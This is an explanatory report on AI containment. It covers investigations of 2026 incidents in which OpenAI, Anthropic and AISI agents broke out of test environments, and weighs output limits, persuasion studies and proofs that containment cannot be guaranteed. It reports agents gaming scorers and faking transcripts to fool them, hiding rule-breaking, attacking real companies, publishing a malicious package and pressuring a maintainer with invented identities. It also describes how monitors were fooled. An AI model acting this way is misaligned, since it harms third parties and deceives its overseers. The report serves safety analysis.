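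METR looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. But if METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the reason for the attack.

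Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the research model. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent found that its browser had full permissions on the machine, used them to change the time and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which are both useful in ordinary work.

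The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. But such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

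### What the investigators could not check

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or its response. The only detailed evidence on those matters is OpenAI's own account, which METR did not see before publication.

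The team could not run the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it allowed METR to print only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting choices.

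There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the team had AI agents read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied. The agents in the incident had also learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, in the hope of fooling the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one such fake. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motive.

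### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had already reported an escape in April, but in that case researchers had told the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to try to get out of its sandbox. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), it found a way onto the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. The escape itself shows ability rather than misalignment. More worryingly, the model then posted details of the escape online, which went beyond its instructions.

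After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. These were escapes because the sandboxes were supposed to be sealed, even though Claude did not have to break through anything to get out.

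In the first case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs the model attacked the real company, and it gained access to several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the systems were real and carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers get their packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

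Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that the models at both companies seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursuing independent goals.

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, some of them on federal, state and local government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic considered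 the new cases less severe than the earlier ones. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), they occurred in internal use as well as in tests, and Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS adds that the disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, also mentions disclosures by Google DeepMind and Meta.

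### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case of its own on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had created.

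AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm. It also stressed that the agents had not escaped from their sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. The incident is still relevant to containment because the sandbox protected AISI's other systems from the agents but did little to protect anyone else.

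In some runs, the agent went beyond its limits after faulty instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within them. In others, it did so even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain its behavior.

### Security failure or alignment failure

The disclosures started an argument over what had failed. Many security practitioners blamed organisations for neglecting basic precautions, while many safety researchers blamed misaligned models. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and AISI has no models to sell.

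Anthropic initially favoured the security explanation for its own cases, and in July called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). On this account, Claude had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of a simulation, because its instructions said that it had no internet access. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison also held the operator responsible, writing that it was AISI that had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

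Plenty of evidence shows that precautions were missing. OpenAI let many sandboxes share a server and a password, and allowed the June run to continue after finding agents abusing both. On 19 July agents took over one of its machines through a Linux flaw that was already public. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and neither it nor Irregular had checked that the configuration was right. AISI gave its agents open internet access without monitoring designed to watch them as they worked, and admits it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved. All of these faults could have been fixed without new research.

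However, "basic precautions" does not fully describe what the OpenAI case required. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server, which quick patching could not have fixed, and they were online again within two days of the rebuild. Giving high-risk runs no shared server to attack would have worked, but that is a more expensive form of isolation.

The security explanation is incomplete because an open connection accounts for how an agent could attack a stranger's computer, but not for why it did. AISI's runs allow a rough comparison between models in similar conditions, and the same open connection led to very different results depending on the model. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. This does not prove that Mythos 5 was worse aligned, because a less capable model may not have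 thought of such actions or managed to carry them out.

Anthropic changed its mind after studying its cases more closely. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September Anthropic described these problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI incident, each time making it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Reruns also cast doubt on the most reassuring of the July cases, in which a research model had stopped of its own accord. In most of these reruns, the model kept attacking.

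There is some experimental evidence that training causes such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, whereas before this training it did nothing as severe. This fits OpenAI's finding that cheating increased during the training of its research model. The evidence from the simulations is limited because another AI model made up the responses of the systems under attack, and an agent may behave differently when it faces real ones.

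Poor instructions, rather than misalignment, may explain some of the agents' behavior, but not all of it. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that it uses in its public products. Anthropic's prompts had set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and AISI had not told its agents to stay within bounds online. Better instructions would be an easy improvement to make and would probably be effective. But the ExploitGym agents were clearly told to use only the intended vulnerability, and they understood this rule well enough to spend days trying to hide that they had broken it.

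Both the security failure and the models' misalignment therefore seem to explain the escapes, but the security failure matters more for containment, because test environments have to hold models whose alignment is unknown. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated, even though it now regards the models' behaviour as misaligned.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the two camps, arguing that known methods would have prevented the OpenAI incident but may not be enough for later models. The record supports the first claim. Stopping the run on 27 June would have required no new technology. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which a model checks agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached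 Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and the June alert shows that staff may not act on a warning.

The second part is a forecast, so the incidents are only weak evidence of whether it is true. Newer models may behave better. In a simulated version of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But a model that misbehaves less often may do more damage when it does, and it may be harder to catch. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but the company built them after it knew what to look for.

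## Limiting what a contained system can say to people

An AI system behind a perfect air gap can still affect the world if people read what it writes. A reader may follow its advice, build what it designs or decide to give it more access. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect containment and find that the system can still influence its readers, because bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence require only text. Operators can restrict the output, but each restriction also makes the system less useful.

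### Systems that only answer questions

Writers on AI safety call a system that only answers questions an oracle, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to Bostrom. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and Bostrom returned to it in *Superintelligence*. People give the system a question and any background data it needs, the system answers in ordinary language, and people decide what to do with the answer.

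An oracle can still mislead its readers on purpose, and it can also do harm while trying only to be accurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may choose a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if it names the bank most likely to fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. People who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that helps prevent them.

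Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which publishing a profit forecast changes a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the company is on course to make 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore learn to forecast 10.5 and raise the company's profit by 75 per cent without intending to.

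Their remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automated system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the operators switch the oracle off with no reward before they read the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is higher the closer the answer is to the outcome. The oracle does best by giving the value of F that it would expect if nobody read the answer, which is 6 in the example. It has nothing to gain by manipulating its readers, because it earns nothing when it has any.

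This works only for questions that an automated system can score. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test the treatment even when they could not see the answer. The oracle also forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so in the example the forecast is off by 1.8 whenever people read it. And the oracle must be unable to tamper with the scoring, which is hard to ensure, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their scorer worked.

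### Limiting the number of possible answers

A simpler precaution is to allow the system only a few answers. Choosing one of n possible answers conveys at most log₂(n) bits of information. A page of 3,000 characters carries roughly 3,000 bits, based on Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of about one bit per letter of English.

| Permitted output | Possible answers | Bits | What the operators give up |
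|---|---|---|---|
| A page of text | About 10⁹⁰⁰ | About 3,000 | Longer documents |
| One of 1,024 listed designs | 1,024 | 10 | Explanations, and any design that is not on the list |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | Choosing among many designs with a single question |

People can inspect all 1,024 designs on a list before asking a system which is best, but they cannot inspect every page of text it might write. The list is a major limitation, though, because people have to produce the designs themselves, and the system can only choose one of theirs even if it could have invented a better one. If the system could only answer yes or no, they would need ten questions to identify the best design, and they would still not learn why it was best.

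Armstrong and O'Rourke call a system restricted in this way a low-bandwidth oracle. Its operators either draw up a list of safe answers or keep every message shorter than the shortest one that could be dangerous. This limit applies whatever the system's aims are, which makes it a purer form of containment than the counterfactual oracle. But nobody knows how short a dangerous message can be. The number of bits in a message measures how much room the system has to argue or smuggle out instructions, but not how much depends on its answer. Even a single bit can do great harm if people rely on it, such as a false "yes" when they ask whether a reactor design is safe.

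Short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose operators consider 5 bits safe but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. The operators can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first answer before they ask for the second, but half an answer is often impossible to check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed how little room a message needs by communicating through folder names.

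### Resets and tripwires

Operators can also wipe the system's memory after each question, so that it cannot spread a plan over many conversations. A fresh copy receives each question and the data, and gives one answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the system's reward should depend only on the current answer. Otherwise it might accept a lower reward now to influence its readers in a way that raises its reward later.

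Resets complicate long projects because someone has to give each new copy the earlier work, which may contain messages from earlier copies. Two copies of the same model may also arrive at the same plan without communicating, because they reason alike. And the operators remember their earlier conversations, so a doubt or sympathy that one copy plants in them will still be there when they talk to the next.

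Tripwires halt a contained system if it does something suspicious. They don't restrict what people can ask or what the system can answer, so honest users lose little. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests using bait, such as an apparent internet connection that actually triggers a shutdown. However, a capable system may recognise the bait, and a tripwire cannot detect a persuasive answer that looks like a good one.

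A tripwire also has to stop the system without waiting for human approval. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June identified the right agents, but staff let them continue. Having another AI model read the answers first does not fully solve the problem, because a monitor can be persuaded too. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the real internet was a simulation.

### The AI-box role plays

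Many people doubt that any text could persuade them to release a dangerous system. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing this in a role play. One player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They chat by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and wins if the AI has not been released when time runs out.

Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote after the first two games, the AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats, and cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and cannot consult friends. Neither player may reveal anything but the result without the other's consent.

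Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and won three. He won the first two, in March and July 2002, when he stood to lose only $10 and $20. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that people later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, then stopped because he disliked how losing affected him.

He has never published the transcripts, because he wanted to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would not have worked on them. But the secrecy also means that nobody else can tell whether he exploited a general human weakness or something peculiar to the game. He has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

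Others have played the game since. One gatekeeper described the experience in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. A player known as Tuxedage won a game as the AI, then played two more to find out whether the win was luck, and lost both. One of the losses lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words.

The games show that some people who feel sure they would refuse can change their minds after a conversation with another human, contrary to the claim that no words could persuade them. But the games cannot show how often this would happen. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was not random, because the gatekeepers volunteered and the same person played the AI every time. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

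It is also unclear whether the artificial setting makes release more or less likely. A gatekeeper in a game can let the AI out because the story seems to call for it, and no one gets hurt. A real operator would have far more to lose, but a real system could offer a working drug, while a player can only pretend to. The rules also exclude the obvious precautions. A laboratory could require several people to agree to a release, and could give no release authority to those who talk to the system. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to run them.

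### Experiments on persuasion

Controlled experiments now give much better evidence about how persuasive AI models are, although none tests a gatekeeper. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared a model with humans who had a financial incentive to persuade people taking a quiz. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which AI models shifted views on immigration by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion.

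*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of AI against human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

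Much of the difference came from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed and compared it with debaters who had practised against the AI, its lead fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points. The model also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

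This supports limits on output, because it shows that a cap on length can weaken persuasion even when the content is unrestricted. But the capped model was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinion by 9.7 points. Careful reading may not help much either, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and participants were poor at detecting when their partner had made things up.

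Releasing a contained system is an action, and changing a person's opinion may not lead them to take it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the signing rate for real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments showed no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour, so a model's record of changing opinions is a poor guide to whether it can get people to act.

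Other experiments found large effects on what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 per cent of people in one condition chose a sponsored book after an AI model promoted it in a chat. Random choice among the five books would have given 20 per cent. An operator choosing among designs that an AI describes is in a fairly similar position, but has more reason to be careful.

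Persuasion seems to be much weaker when it has to stay hidden. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

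The chatbot rarely found a chance to bring up the policy, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it do so. When it did mention the policy, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, participants were slightly more likely to find it biased. An operator would not be protected by missing such mentions, because reading the system's output is part of the job. But the result suggests that brief asides in answers on other topics have little effect, at least with current models told to be subtle.

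AI's effect on opinion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This does little to help containment, since an operator needs to release the system only once. However, the participants in these studies had little reason to resist, and none of the experiments involved trained staff who knew that the system might be trying to get out. In the closest real case, the AISI incident, the software maintainer resisted the agent's attempts to use invented identities.

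### Whether a system confined to answers can compete

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and later that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. He called such a system a tool: it works out the best action and reports it, while an agent would also carry it out. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies that agents will outcompete tools.

The first is economic. People want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a means to that. Human approval also slows everything down. If people account for a share h of the time a decision takes, then making the rest of the process instantaneous can speed it up by a factor of at most

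1 / h

If human work takes up half the time in a process, speeding up the AI can at most double the overall speed. As the AI gets faster, human work takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the owner gains more by removing it. People may also stop adding much. Gwern notes that in chess tournaments where humans and programs played as teams, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007.

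Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment and decide what to try next, while a tool has to work with what people give it. An agent can also do everything a tool does by taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This argument is sound about ability, but it leaves out the harm from accidents. A hospital might reasonably prefer a less capable system that cannot change a prescription. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

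A tool may even honestly recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal will use the owner's best resources, which may include the AI itself, so that plan could involve letting the AI act.

One reply to Gwern is that some valuable work needs only a narrow output. Bostrom noted that people can easily check the answers to certain problems even when finding them is very hard. For example, the two prime factors of a very large number may run to hundreds of digits, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Only one pair is correct, so the system cannot hide a message in a correct answer. The number of answers that would pass the check matters more than their length.

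Mathematical proofs are a harder case, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and a system could choose among them to convey something. To avoid this, a proof checker can verify the proof inside the box and release only one bit, accepted or rejected. If the proof is accepted, the operators learn that the theorem is true without reading the proof, provided the checker has no flaw that a proof could be written to exploit. The operators also have to state the theorem correctly, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, as happened with the blank field in Moon and Varshney's safety policy. Mathematicians usually want to understand a proof as well, which requires reading it.

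Narrow outputs would suit some other work, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, but not most of what companies now build agents to do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. A coding agent, for example, has to run its program, see what breaks and try again. Gwern's argument is strong here because a model that could only suggest code would leave all of that to a person.

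Operators can recover part of the benefit by letting an agent act freely inside a sealed sandbox and releasing only the finished work. This works much better for programming and mathematics, where the agent can test its ideas without outside help, than for sales or open-ended research. But a finished program can carry far more information than a yes or no, and once running, it can act with whatever permissions its new machine gives it without having to persuade anyone. Reviewers may have thousands of lines to read, and they will probably read less closely the more often the agent has been right.

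## The proof that containment cannot be guaranteed, and what it leaves open

A reviewer who must approve thousands of lines of an agent's code would like a program that determines whether running the code will do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof is short and sound, but it shows much less than the title suggests.

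### The halting problem

The proof rests on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. Running a program doesn't always show which kind it is, because one that is still going after a week might stop the next day. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will halt on that input.

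Suppose a procedure called Halt could always determine whether a given program would halt on a given input. A programmer could use it to write a program G, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If Halt returns yes, G runs forever. If it returns no, G halts. When G is given its own text, Halt's output is about G itself, and G does the opposite. Halt is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

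*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halt to a library catalogue that lists which books will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what it lists.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues write R for an AI system's program and D for its input, which can include the state of the world. They define a procedure Harm(R, D), which reports whether running R on D will harm humans. A second procedure, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm reports danger and otherwise allows it. They then show that Harm cannot exist:

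1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out an instruction that harms humans.
3. T only computes, so it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
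5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system can simulate any other program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no procedure can contain such a system in every situation.

The proof shows that no single procedure can correctly judge every program on every input, but particular programs can still be easy to judge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. It adds that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The containment proof also doesn't imply that mistakes will be common.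 Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a checker's error rate could be arbitrarily small, though not zero. They also note that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war.

Even so, it is very hard to tell whether some short programs will ever halt. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the busy beaver problem, which is to find the halting program of a given size that writes the most symbols. When they wrote, mathematicians could not solve it even for programs with five internal states, because about 40 of these seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 after years of work, though these programs are far simpler than any AI system.

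The difficulty also lies mostly in confirming that a program will never do a forbidden thing. Anyone can confirm that a program does such a thing by running it until it does, as Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program might, for example, look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do harm if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture holds for every number checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but it was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. To clear this program, a checker would have to settle the conjecture.

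CSER also replies that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. This is reasonable for a diagnostic system but not for a coding agent, which has to write and run programs. Four other replies leave the agent more freedom, but each has a drawback.

### Finite memory and deadlines

Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory. A real machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so a program that has run for 2ᵐ steps without doing harm must have returned to an earlier state. From then on it repeats itself and never does harm. A checker could therefore judge any program on a real machine, but it would take far too long. A machine with just 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

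A deadline helps more, because if the operators will stop every program after T steps, the checker can find out whether a program does harm before then by running it for T steps in a sandbox. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof again uses Turing's trick, in which a program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that finishes well before the deadline is therefore wrong about that program.

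Pérez-Acle wrote a program of this kind against each of eight checkers, with eight different deadlines. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven were wrong at every deadline, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. Checking a program infallibly in advance therefore saves little or no time compared with running it in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden step if the program reaches it.

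Ordinary programs are much easier to check, and the hard cases are mostly programs written to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent did the forbidden thing. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any length.

### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build systems they can check, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards. They want AI systems that always halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. But a chatbot repeats the pass for each piece of text, and an agent repeats that whole process until it finishes its task, so neither is guaranteed to stop on its own.

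The simplest remedy is a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest a reward that falls as time passes, such as

U = R(s) − αe^(βt)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the running time, and α and β are positive constants. Eventually the time penalty outweighs any reward, so the system does best by stopping. The counter is the better form of containment, because it works whatever the system is trying to do, while the penalty works only on a system that pursues U. Either one will cut off some long tasks before they are finished.

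A system that always halts can be checked in principle, but it can still do harm before it halts. Checking every possible input is infeasible. A prompt of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, so there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The filter takes extra computing time and may make the system less accurate. They admit that the main difficulty is defining what the filter should reject. If the output is itself a program, the filter has to judge whether that program is harmful, which is the problem Alfonseca and colleagues started with.

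### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A checker can avoid every dangerous mistake by allowing only the programs it can prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel.

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that a finite proof can cover endless runs by using an invariant. An invariant is a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out harm. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and only ever goes up by 2, it will always be even, so a program that does harm only when the counter reaches 7 is safe however long it runs.

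But Pérez-Acle shows that any such checker also rejects infinitely many safe programs, including one about as long as the checker itself. This program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does harm only if it finds one. A reliable checker can never accept such a proof, so the program never does harm, but the checker still rejects it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) similarly shows that every fixed verifier has a level of complexity above which it cannot certify even systems that follow the rules.

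Refusing programs written to defeat the checker does no harm, but refusing useful ones is a real loss. In Pérez-Acle's tests on toy machines, a crude rule that refused any machine containing the forbidden instruction accepted 72 per cent of the safe machines with three states and only 47 per cent of those with five. More careful methods certified 98 per cent of all programs of up to four instructions. Real software is so much larger that we can infer little about it from either result.

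However, Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable list of programs is enough if it includes everything the operator must run and nothing harmful. The checker does not have to accept every safe program. A hospital could probably manage with a short list. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal proof suits restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. Their argument is about how useful a provably safe system would be, and does not show that building one is impossible.

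A proof also depends on the software that checks it. Kang and Kim report that recent versions of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several flaws that could make it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had used one of these flaws to produce two "proofs" of a false statement. The proof may also describe a system that differs from the one in use, a weakness shared by the formally verified containers described earlier.

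### Isolation without prediction

Isolation avoids the theorem most directly, because a sandbox limits what a program can do without predicting what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude isolation from their definition of containment. They call a system containable only if its operators can block it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A computer locked in a vault fails this test, because the vault blocks harmless actions too. They object to total isolation on practical grounds, because it gives up the benefits of AI.

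The proof itself relies on isolation, because step 3 assumes that T can run without affecting anyone. HaltHarm becomes dangerous only at its last instruction. If the sandbox blocks that instruction, HaltHarm is harmless whether or not T halts.

In practice, a sandbox cannot prevent all harm to humans by removing a single instruction, because a system can also do harm through what it persuades people to do. Kang and Kim point out that isolation replaces a claim about the program with a claim about the sandbox, that every path out goes through something that enforces the rules. Engineers still need to verify that claim, which they can do if the paths are few enough to list. OpenAI's package server was a path that the controls did not fully cover.

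### The argument from unforeseen routes

A common objection to containment is that the defender must foresee every route out, while the system needs to find only one. Kang and Kim state this in terms of logic. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that sandbox P, given input x, has allowed an escape within s steps. Then

P is safe if, for every x and every s, Viol(P, x, s) is false.

P is unsafe if, for some x and some s, Viol(P, x, s) is true.

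A sandbox can withstand any number of attacks and still be unsafe, as a single successful attack would prove. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software in 1970, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. OpenAI, for example, had tested its sandbox before the July escape.

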